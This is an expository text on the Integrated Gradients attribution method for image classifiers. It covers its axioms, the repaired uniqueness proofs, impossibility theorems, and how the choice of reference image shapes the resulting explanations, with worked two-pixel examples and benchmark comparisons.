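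Completeness makes it meaningful to add attributions over a region. If the reference image scores close to zero, the total over all pixels nearly equals the score, and an engineer can calculate how much of it came from the boat and how much from the water. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active. Pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

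The 2017 paper stated the result for any score that is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that these conditions are too weak. For example, the curve known as Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 but has zero slope almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected version requires that the score's steepness be limited, which is true of ordinary networks, and that the score have a gradient at almost every point of the path.

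The second condition can fail. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two inputs are equal along the whole path, so neither partial derivative exists there and the attributions are undefined. Software still returns attributions because it has a rule for breaking ties. Depending on the rule, they may be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5), all of which add up to the correct total of 1.

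### Computing the integral

Computers replace the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced blends:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

Each blend requires one backward pass, so 50 steps take about as much computation as SmoothGrad with 50 copies. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with the actual difference in score, and using more steps if the two don't match.

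Twenty steps can be too few for an image classifier. If the score rises mostly in the first fifth of the path, only four of the twenty blended images fall in that part.

The check is worth doing because it takes little computation, but it tests only the total of the attributions. If one pixel's attribution is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the total is still right. Doubling the number of steps and looking for changes in the map would catch some of these errors.

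### A saturated score

The levelling-off score from the first section, $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, rises from 0 to 1 between a reference value of 0 and an input of $x=2$. Its slope is 1 along the first half of this path and 0 along the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference between the input and the reference gives an attribution of $2\times0.5=1$, the whole rise in the score.

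The numerical sum comes close to this. With 20 steps it gives 0.90, because one of the blends lands exactly on the corner, where software usually sets a ReLU's slope to zero. With 100 steps it gives 0.98. Taking the gradient at the middle of each of the 20 steps, instead of the end, gives exactly 1.

Signed SmoothGrad only partly corrects for saturation. The slope at a noisy copy is 1 if the copy is below 1 and 0 otherwise, so the average slope is the probability that the noise is less than −1, which is $\Phi(-1/\sigma)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

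| Method at $x=2$ | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Signed SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.5$ | 0.02 |
| Signed SmoothGrad, $\sigma=1$ | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference value 0 | 1 |

At $\sigma=1$ the noise is as wide as the whole rising stretch. More noise raises the average further, but never above 0.5, because half the copies move away from the rising stretch. The SmoothGrad numbers are slopes and the last number is an amount of score, so they are not directly comparable. Multiplying the 0.16 by the distance of 2 converts it to an amount of score, but the result is still only 0.32.

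### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the method by listing properties that any attribution method should have. Besides completeness, there are five:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the reference image differ in a single input and have different scores, that input gets a non-zero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same score to every possible input get the same attributions.
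- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: an input that never affects the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the reference image, they get equal attributions.

The sensitivity axiom is poorly named, since it has little to do with sensitivity in the sense of a slope. The gradient violates the axiom, as the saturated score shows.

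Implementation invariance rules out some of the method's rivals. DeepLIFT, for example, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on the reference image, then passes credit back layer by layer. The 2017 paper gives two networks for which this goes wrong:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

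The functions $f$ and $g$ have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT's standard rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because it uses only the gradient of the whole function.

Signed SmoothGrad, averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the image, also satisfies implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and symmetry. It doesn't satisfy completeness, and it violates sensitivity when the score is a V-shaped function of a pixel's value and the pixel is at the bottom of the V, because the slopes on either side cancel. Completeness and sensitivity are therefore the axioms that separate SmoothGrad from Integrated Gradients, and both are defined relative to a reference image, which SmoothGrad doesn't have.

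### Why a straight line?

A path method integrates the gradient along a path, not necessarily straight, from the reference image to the image being explained. All path methods are complete, but they divide the credit differently. Suppose the score is $x_1x_2$, the reference is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 1). The straight path gives each input 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the score stays at 0 until $x_2$ increases.

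Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and because they believed it was the only one that satisfies symmetry.

They also acknowledged that averaging over several paths can satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of sharing costs, switches the inputs one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, in every possible order, and averages the credit each one gets. Take $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference:

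| | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Switch $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Switch $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik (average of the two) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |

On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so only $x_1$ affects the minimum. Shapley-Shubik gives both inputs equal credit because the score would be zero if either were missing. The researchers called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these answers. Their practical objections to Shapley-Shubik are stronger. An image has an enormous number of possible orders, and the half-switched pictures may look like nothing in the training data.

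The same example shows that the straight line can make attributions too sensitive to small changes in the image. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ at (1, 1.01) but all of it to $x_2$ at (1, 0.99), although the change in the second pixel is invisible. Shapley-Shubik's split hardly changes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves more generally that, for networks with ReLUs or max functions, there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change as the image changes. If the network's gradient changes at a limited rate, the attributions do too.

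### Repairing the uniqueness argument

The original argument that Integrated Gradients is unique had errors in both of its steps. The first step was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and the second was that the straight line is the only symmetric path.

For the first step, the 2017 paper used a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't apply to image classifiers. It assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that no user pays a negative share, but a brighter pixel can easily lower a class score.

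Their counterexample is a path that doubles back. A simple case uses the score $x_1x_2$ again, with the image at (0.5, 1) and the reference at (0, 0). The path first raises $x_1$ to 1, which leaves the score at 0, then raises $x_2$ to 1, which gives $x_2$ a contribution of 1. Finally, it lowers $x_1$ to 0.5, which gives $x_1$ a contribution of −0.5. The contributions sum to 0.5, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But $x_1$'s contribution is negative even though raising $x_1$ never lowers the score. This could not happen with a path that moves each input in only one direction, or with an average of such paths.

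Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such cases by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving any input towards its value in the image never lowers the score, no input gets a negative attribution. Only one-directional path methods and averages of them satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy. The result holds for smooth scores, and extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along corners in the score.

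Completeness also no longer implies the sensitivity axiom if the path can double back. On a straight line, an input that has the same value in both images gets zero, so if only one input differs, it must receive the whole difference in score. On a path that doubles back, the other inputs can change and then return to their original values, and they can receive part of that difference.

The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable inputs have equal values in both images. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method whose paths are straight in those cases and curved in others. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line. The axiom rarely applies to photographs anyway, because two pixels can hardly ever be swapped in every image without changing a real classifier's score.

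Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later found several sets of axioms that uniquely determine Integrated Gradients. In one set, Integrated Gradients is the only method using a single one-directional path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions. For an image, the attributions stay the same if pixel values are stored from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, as long as the reference image is converted too.

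Another set of requirements includes proportionality: if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero, each input gets credit in proportion to its size. The researchers admit that this seems more sensible for dividing costs than for explaining a network. Under a third set, if the score's slope for one input is at least as large as for another along the way from the reference to the image, the first input must get at least as much credit per unit of change.

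A fourth starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (2, 2) with a reference of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the score because 100 of the 101 factors are $x_1$. The Shapley value gives each input half. The Integrated Gradients rule for products, together with a continuity condition, determines the method for smooth scores.

So the uniqueness claim holds only if one accepts the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist.

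### From axioms to reliability

These results don't help choose a reference image, because the axioms hold for every reference image. For the saturated score at $x=2$, a reference value of 0 gives an attribution of 1, and a reference value of 1.5 gives an attribution of 0. Both attributions satisfy completeness, because each equals the change in the score from the reference value to $x=2$.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that once a path is fixed, including its starting point, a reasonable set of axioms leaves only one way to divide the credit along it. Choosing the path is a separate problem, and they call completeness "necessary but not sufficient". Completeness is easy to satisfy; for example, a method that gives the entire score difference to the top left pixel of every image is complete, linear and implementation-invariant.

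Axioms also cannot establish that a map is useful for a particular purpose. Sarpong and Commey note that "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about any dataset. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites a proof by Wilming and colleagues that Integrated Gradients gives credit to suppressor variables, which are statistically unrelated to the prediction target. Suppose a network estimates an object's brightness and subtracts the brightness of a background pixel to correct for the lighting. The background pixel carries no information about the object, but it gets a non-zero attribution whenever it differs from the reference. This would mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease, although it is not an error about the network, which does use that pixel.

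### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2024) raised a more serious challenge. A user might use an attribution to infer how the model behaves, for example whether the score would rise if a feature increased slightly. The paper proved that for any complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients, such inferences can fail to beat random guessing.

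A special case shows why. Suppose the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel. Linearity lets us treat each function on its own, dummy assigns all its credit to its own pixel, and completeness sets the amount:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_j = f_j(x_j)-f_j(x_j')$$

Only the two endpoints appear in $A_j$, so what the function does close to the image is irrelevant.

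An Integrated Gradients attribution doesn't show whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the score. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.8 and a reference value of 0. In model A, the score equals the pixel value. In model B, the score starts at 0, rises with a slope of 1.5 until the pixel reaches 0.6, then falls with a slope of 0.5. Both scores go from 0 to 0.8, so the pixel's attribution is 0.8 in both models. But brightening the pixel slightly would raise the score in A and lower it in B. The gradient does show this difference, since it is +1 in A and −0.5 in B.

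The theorem applies only to classes of models, such as neural networks, whose behaviour near the image can differ from their behaviour further away. It doesn't apply to linear models, because dividing the attribution by the difference factor gives their slope everywhere. The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show whether training ever produces troublesome pairs like A and B. It doesn't cover signed SmoothGrad, which is linear but not complete.

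Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is too broad, since Integrated Gradients does satisfy its axioms. The result concerns what a user can conclude from the numbers. Integrated Gradients fails here because of the same property that made it succeed on the saturated score, where it gave a credit of 1 to an input that no longer had any local effect. In both cases, a user who reads a contribution as a sensitivity will be wrong.

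Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Blacking out the background of the camera picture in the first section was a test of this kind. Such a test answers only one question at a time, but its result doesn't depend on a theory of how to divide credit among pixels.

Later papers have mostly extended the result instead of disputing it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a simple list of credits cannot capture a highly non-linear model. Its theorems show that attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead, which seems sensible for photographs because a single pixel rarely means much.

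Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, showed that a gradient is not always an informative explanation. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of functions that could have produced it less complex, as measured by how well those functions can fit random labels. If all we know about the score is that it is differentiable, its gradient at one image is not informative. It becomes informative if the score is known to have small slopes and little curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. SmoothGrad offers no such guarantee, because an average over noisy copies of an image can hide large differences between their gradients. The proofs cover the raw gradient and tabular data, and they leave images to future work.

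Two other theorems are about stability. Fokkema (2023) proved that no single method can always point to a change that would alter the decision and also remain stable under small changes to the input, and gave counterexamples for both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which has computer-checked proofs, shows that equally good models can rank strongly correlated features in opposite orders, so no single ranking can be faithful to all of these models. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so retraining a classifier may change the map for a photograph even if the accuracy stays the same. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this second problem for one fixed network and one reference image.

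## Why the choice of reference image changes the explanation

Integrated Gradients gives a single explanation for a given network, input and reference image. Changing the reference image can change the explanation greatly, even for a network that only subtracts one number from another.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, a background pixel $x_1$ and an object pixel $x_2$, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score $F = x_1 - x_2$ is a crude detector of dark objects on light backgrounds. If the background is 0.9 and the object is 0.1, the score is 0.8. The slope is +1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ whatever the pixel values, so each pixel's attribution is its slope times the difference factor, which is the pixel's value minus its reference value.

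| Reference image | Score of the reference | Credit to ground | Credit to object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the detector relies on the background. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients attributes more than the entire score to the background and a small negative amount to the object. With a white reference, the two attributions are reversed.

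The usual checks don't help choose between the three reference images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference image with a score near zero, but all three score exactly 0, and all three satisfy completeness. A uniform grey of any value $r$ gives attributions of $0.9-r$ and $r-0.1$, which always add up to 0.8. Depending on $r$, the ground's attribution can be anything from −0.1 to 0.9.

In a deep network, the reference image has a second effect. It is one end of the path, so changing it changes the blended pictures at which the method takes its gradients. Blends with black are dim and blends with white are washed out, so the network may respond to them differently. Simple arithmetic converts one map into another in the two-pixel case, but with a deep network one has to run the method again for each new reference image.

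### Why no reference image is the correct one

The example reflects a general argument:

1. To credit a pixel with part of a score, one has to know what the score would be without that pixel.
2. No pixel value means "missing".
3. Any value that stands in for a missing pixel carries information of its own.
4. So the credit depends on a convention about what stands in for a missing pixel.

Sundararajan and colleagues support the first premise by observing that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The method's mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, where absence is well defined because a player is either in a coalition or not.

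Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that nothing can be measured without a baseline, just as a car's speed means nothing without a stationary object to compare it with. This claim is stronger than necessary. A gradient measures sensitivity without removing anything, so measuring contributions requires a baseline, but measuring other kinds of importance may not.

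Ordinary image classifiers need a number for every pixel, so they have no way to represent a missing pixel, and setting one to zero just gives it another value. A network trained on images with some regions marked as missing would be an exception. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference value is also 0, Integrated Gradients attributes none of the patient's high risk to blood sugar, even though such a reading would be fatal.

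Cui and Fan argue that black is the natural default because both people and models understand pictures through their pixel values, which start at 0. But 0 means black only because of how screens and cameras encode light. In a file for a printing press, the numbers are amounts of ink, so 0 means white paper.

Cui and Fan themselves provide evidence for the third premise. They fed a black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, and it still produced boxes and class scores. An ImageNet classifier can't give an empty answer either, because its 1,000 probabilities must add up to one, so at least one class gets 0.1% or more for a black image.

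Sarpong and Commey describe the reference image as the answer to the question "compared to what?" Some comparisons suit a given purpose better than others, so it helps to know what purpose the reference is supposed to serve.

### Absence, neutrality and contrast

Researchers use the reference image to represent an absence of information, a neutral prediction, or an alternative that the user wants to compare with the picture, and these can be three different images.

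Sundararajan and colleagues ask for both absence and neutrality in the reference image, because neutrality alone isn't enough. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope could reduce its score for "elephant" to zero. The image would then be neutral for "elephant", but it would still show a microscope, and the map could contain artefacts of it. They therefore want the reference to convey "a complete absence of signal" as well. They think a black image and an image of random noise both do this, although black may show edges more cleanly.

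A "neutral" reference can mean either that the class in question has a score near zero or that the network has no preference among the classes. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the second meaning, with equal probabilities for all classes as its reference. The two meanings are numerically close with 1,000 classes, where equal probabilities are 0.001 each, but far apart with two classes, where they are 0.5 each. If a picture has a probability of 0.99, there is 0.99 to divide among the pixels when the reference scores 0, but only 0.49 when it scores 0.5.

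A reference that serves as a contrast need not be empty or neutral. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers that detect tumours in scanned tissue slides. For a slide with a tumour, the method takes its reference from slides without one. This reference is not empty, because healthy tissue is full of information, and it is not neutral, because a good classifier should be confident that it contains no tumour. But it is the comparison a pathologist would want. The paper rejects a zero reference because it may have an unintended meaning to the network, and the dataset average because it often favours the more common class.

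Reading explanations as contrasts also makes sense of the two-pixel picture. If the reference is empty ground, (0.9, 0.9), the object gets all 0.8 of the credit. If the reference has the object's colour everywhere, (0.1, 0.1), the ground gets all 0.8. Both are correct, because the first explains how adding a dark object changed the score and the second explains how adding a light background changed it.

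### The usual references and their distortions

Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a pixel that matches its reference value, so *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the method as blind to the reference colour. With a black reference, for instance, the explanation doesn't highlight the black parts of a killer whale, although they make up most of the animal.

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel and the reference, so pixels close to the reference colour get little credit. With a black reference, that difference is the pixel's own brightness, and a pixel at 0.9 gets 18 times as much credit as a pixel at 0.05 with the same average slope. With a white reference, bright pixels get little credit instead, so most of a white swan would be missing from the explanation.

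In a colour picture, Integrated Gradients treats each channel separately and gives no credit to a channel value that matches the reference. A pure yellow pixel has full red, full green and no blue. With a black reference, only its red and green values can get credit, although the lack of blue is what distinguishes yellow from white. With a white reference, only its blue value can.

Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a pixel that has the same colour as the corresponding pixel in the reference image. This is a fault only if that colour carries information. A black pixel may represent missing information in one picture and part of a whale in another. With a black reference, it gets no credit in either picture, which is right only in the first, where it contributes nothing.

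If the reference image is filled with the average colour of the training photographs, Integrated Gradients tends to give little attribution to pixels near that colour, because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from the reference. For ImageNet the average is close to mid-grey, so black and white pixels both differ substantially from it, but a grey elephant may largely disappear from the explanation.

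A blurred copy of the picture seems a natural reference because blurring removes information, and people also find blurred pictures hard to read. The difference factor is then a pixel's value minus a weighted average of its neighbours. This is large at edges and in fine texture but almost zero inside a smooth patch of any colour, so the map favours outlines. With very little blur, the reference is almost the same as the picture, which leaves hardly any score difference to divide among the pixels. With extreme blur, the reference approaches a single colour, and pixels close to that colour again get almost no attribution.

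The most distant reference replaces every value below 0.5 with 1 and every value above 0.5 with 0. This avoids blindness because the difference factor is always at least 0.5 in size, but the reference is a stark negative of the picture, with the object's outline still visible. In the two-pixel example this reference is (0, 1), which scores −1, so the attributions are 0.9 each and add up to 1.8. The difference factor also jumps at 0.5. Pixels at 0.49 and 0.51 look the same, but their difference factors are −0.51 and +0.51, so their attributions have opposite signs if the network treats them alike.

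Uniform noise gives each pixel a random reference value from the whole range. If that reference happens to be close to the pixel's own value, Integrated Gradients gives the pixel little attribution, even if it matters to the classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, most values have a 10% probability of getting a reference within 0.05. In a 224 by 224 colour image, this affects up to about 15,000 of the 150,528 entries, and a new draw affects different ones.

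When the reference is the picture plus Gaussian noise, the difference factor is the noise with its sign reversed. Even a pixel with a steady positive slope therefore gets positive credit in some draws and negative credit in others. If the noise is too weak to change the score, the credits also add up to zero. Averaging over many draws is a common remedy for random references, but it requires further assumptions.

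Removal tests require a similar choice of fill value for the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried eleven kinds of fill, including random colours and shuffled pixels.

### When zero is not black

Programs often represent the reference image as a tensor (an array of numbers) filled with zeros. Whether this is a black image depends on where it enters the program. Most ImageNet classifiers expect normalised pictures. For each colour channel, the program subtracts the average value in the training photographs and divides by the standard deviation. With the constants that most ImageNet software uses, the colours become:

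| Colour | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −2.12 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| Average colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.64 |

A tensor of zeros represents black if its values are raw pixels, but the average colour if they are already normalised. Two researchers who both report "a zero reference" may therefore have used different colours. The completeness check won't reveal a mix-up, because the attributions add up correctly in both cases. Getting a black reference requires putting a black picture through the same normalisation as the photograph.

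Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, describe their reference as a "black image (zero tensor)". The code in their paper creates a tensor of zeros in the shape of the input picture and has no normalisation step. The reference is therefore black if the program hasn't already normalised the picture, but usually the dataset's average colour if it has. Integrated Gradients performed differently with the zero reference and with a "per-channel mean image". If that mean came from the whole dataset, the zero reference can't have been the average colour, so it was probably black. If the mean came from each picture separately, the results don't show which colour the zero reference was.

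### Shifting every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens to a map when the encoding of the pictures changes and the network's behaviour doesn't. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second version for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every value, so the values ran from −1 to 0. If the shift is $m$ and a neuron in the first layer has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, replacing $b$ with $b - w^Tm$ cancels the shift exactly:

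$$w^T(x+m) + b - w^Tm = w^Tx + b$$

The two networks give every digit the same scores and have the same gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also produce the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

Plain gradients passed this test, both alone and with SmoothGrad. Integrated Gradients passed with a black reference, defined as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value drops by 1 along with every other pixel value, so the difference between the image and the reference stays the same. With a reference of zeros, the maps differed, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second.

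The same happens with the two-pixel picture. Subtracting 1 changes its values to −0.1 and −0.9, and the score is still 0.8. A zero reference now gives the ground −0.1 and the object 0.9, the same attributions as the white reference in the table at the start of this section.

Kindermans and colleagues then found a shift for which the black reference also fails. They added a checkerboard pattern to every digit and adjusted the network to cancel it. The checkerboard appeared in the maps for every reference they tried with Integrated Gradients, although it had no effect on the predictions.

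Suppose each picture has two pixels, and the encoding adds 0.5 to the second pixel of every picture and the network subtracts it again. The picture is now (0.9, 0.6), and the lowest value in the dataset is still 0. With a reference of (0, 0), the object's credit is −0.6 instead of −0.1, because the added 0.5 has become part of its difference factor.

We can fix this by adding the same pattern to the reference image, making it (0, 0.5), which returns the object's credit to −0.1. Integrated Gradients therefore handles any constant shift correctly as long as the reference shifts too. A rule such as "fill the image with zeros" or "use the lowest value" fails because it may pick out a different picture when the encoding changes. The checkerboard is artificial, but nearly every ImageNet program shifts and rescales pixel values when it normalises images.

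### How much the reference matters in practice

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compared reference images using 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. For each reference, the test deleted the pixels with the most credit and measured how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Uniform noise and a set of real training photographs both outperformed most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a reference may benefit from resembling whatever replaces the deleted pixels.

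The article also reports a test that deleted a single box around the centre of each map's highlighted area. In this test, all the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The article's explanation is that objects are usually near the middle of a photograph, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place. The choice of reference may therefore matter more for ranking individual pixels than for finding the general area.

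The ranking of references also doesn't carry over to other kinds of data. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar deletion test on five tabular datasets, including credit card transactions and spam emails. Uniform noise and the most distant reference often did little or no better than a random control, and no reference was consistently best. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise did badly because it lies outside the distribution of the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because uniform noise did well on photographs even though it looks nothing like one.

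More recently, Kim and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a fairly small classifier. They computed the attributions from probabilities and evaluated them with DiffID, which combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and the deletion test removes them in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as the pixels change. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

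| Reference image | DiffID of Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.156 |
| Per-channel mean | 0.272 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 |

Switching from the zero reference to the blurred one nearly doubled the score, which is a large effect for the field. In the same paper's main comparison of ten methods on ResNet18, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference came eighth with a score of 0.159, whereas a score of 0.304 would have put it third.

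Such comparisons may partly measure the choice of reference image rather than the method. Blur Integrated Gradients, a variant that follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one, scored 0.312 in the main comparison, which was 0.153 higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients. Giving the ordinary method a blurred reference raised its score by 0.147. Most of the variant's advantage may therefore come from its starting image rather than its path.

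These numbers show that a benchmark result for Integrated Gradients means little unless it specifies the reference image. They don't show that a blurred reference gives the most faithful map, because they come from one network and one measure, DiffID. DiffID also needs its own fill value, which could favour a reference similar to that value.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve references with a variant of Integrated Gradients that doesn't multiply by the difference between the image and the reference. At each step along the path, it divides the change in the score among the pixels according to their squared gradients, so a pixel can get credit even if it matches the reference. Uniform colours gave results close to those of the zero reference, while other types of reference differed more. This is weak evidence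 that multiplying by the difference causes much of the dependence on colour, because the variant also keeps the pixels' shares nearly equal unless some gradients are large, which would make it less sensitive to almost any change.

### Is the dependence a virtue?

One could reply that none of this is a defect. If every explanation compares the actual case with an alternative, the explanation should change when the alternative changes. A method without a reference image would then still rely on a comparison, without specifying it.

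The reply is right that the results from the black and white references for the two-pixel picture don't contradict each other. Each correctly answers a different question, as the comparison with empty ground did. The reply also works well for the tissue slides, where the user has a definite alternative in mind and the reference represents it.

Treating the reference image as part of the question is less convincing for the ordinary use of Integrated Gradients on photographs. Most people want to know what made the network recognise a goldfinch, not how a goldfinch differs from a black rectangle. The black image is there because the method needs a starting point. If the software chose it, the viewer may not know that the map is a comparison.

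Cui and Fan's analogy with speed also fails in an important way, because changing the reference image can change which pixel mattered more. Suppose two cars travel in the same direction at 50 and 30 kilometres an hour. Measured from a truck doing 20 in that direction, their speeds are 30 and 10, so the first car is still faster by 20. In the two-pixel picture, however, the ground's credit exceeds the object's by 1.0 with a black reference and falls short of it by 1.0 with a white one.

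Choosing a more meaningful reference image is also hard. To explain why a classifier labels a picture as a goldfinch rather than a robin, we need a picture of a robin. Integrated Gradients compares the two pictures pixel by pixel, so if the robin sits on a different branch, the leaves and sky also differ, and the method can attribute part of the change in the classifier's score to them. The ideal reference would be the same photograph with a robin in place of the goldfinch, which someone would have to make.

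## Proposals to reduce dependence on a single reference image

Medical imaging researchers have started to generate references close to the ideal, which is a copy of the image with only the object in question changed. Other proposals average over many references, take a different path from the reference to the image, or change how the score is divided among the pixels along the path. Each proposal replaces one choice with another, so its value depends partly on whether the new choice is easier to justify.

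### Many references instead of one

Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes, averages the attributions over many reference images. If the references come from a distribution $D$, the attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

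To estimate this average, a program picks a random reference $x'$ and a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the gradient at that blend by the difference factor, then repeats this with new random picks and averages the results. Each draw needs one backward pass, so 500 draws take about as much computation as ordinary Integrated Gradients with 500 steps. The attributions add up to the score of the image minus the average score of the references.

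Averaging over a set of references can correct the failure to attribute importance to pixels that match the reference colour. The same failure affects the patient with a blood sugar of 0, which receives no attribution when the reference value is also 0. If the risk is a sum of separate effects, and blood sugar adds 1 to this patient's risk but an average of only 0.05 to the risk of the patients in the reference set, Expected Gradients attributes 0.95 to blood sugar.

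Averaging attributions over many references doesn't always solve the problem. In the two-pixel detector of dark objects, the score is a weighted sum, so this averaging gives the same result as using the average of the references as the only reference. For uniform noise that average is mid-grey (0.5), and both pixels get an attribution of 0.4. A pixel with a value of exactly 0.5 would still get an attribution of zero.

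Expected Gradients also converges more slowly, because it averages over random references as well as over the path. In the two-pixel example with uniform noise, the credit from a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.29. The averaged credit of 0.4 therefore has a standard error of 0.04 after 50 draws and 0.013 after 500. Integrated Gradients with a mid-grey reference gets the exact answer in one step, because the slope is constant.

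Expected Gradients still requires a choice of $D$. If $D$ is Gaussian noise around the image, the method resembles SmoothGrad. Erion and colleagues used training photographs. Both training photographs and uniform noise did well in the deletion test in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Its three authors also worked on Expected Gradients. Blending the input with a training photograph produces unrealistic images, even though the photograph itself is realistic. For example, an image halfway between a goldfinch and a lorry looks like a double exposure.

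Weighted Integrated Gradients, a 2025 method, selects references or weights them by suitability, according to Martino and Tschiatschek's summary. This requires choosing how to measure suitability, and that choice can change the attributions a lot. In the two-pixel picture, with one black and one white reference, equal weights give each pixel an attribution of 0.4. Weights of 75% for black and 25% for white give the background 0.65 and the object 0.15.

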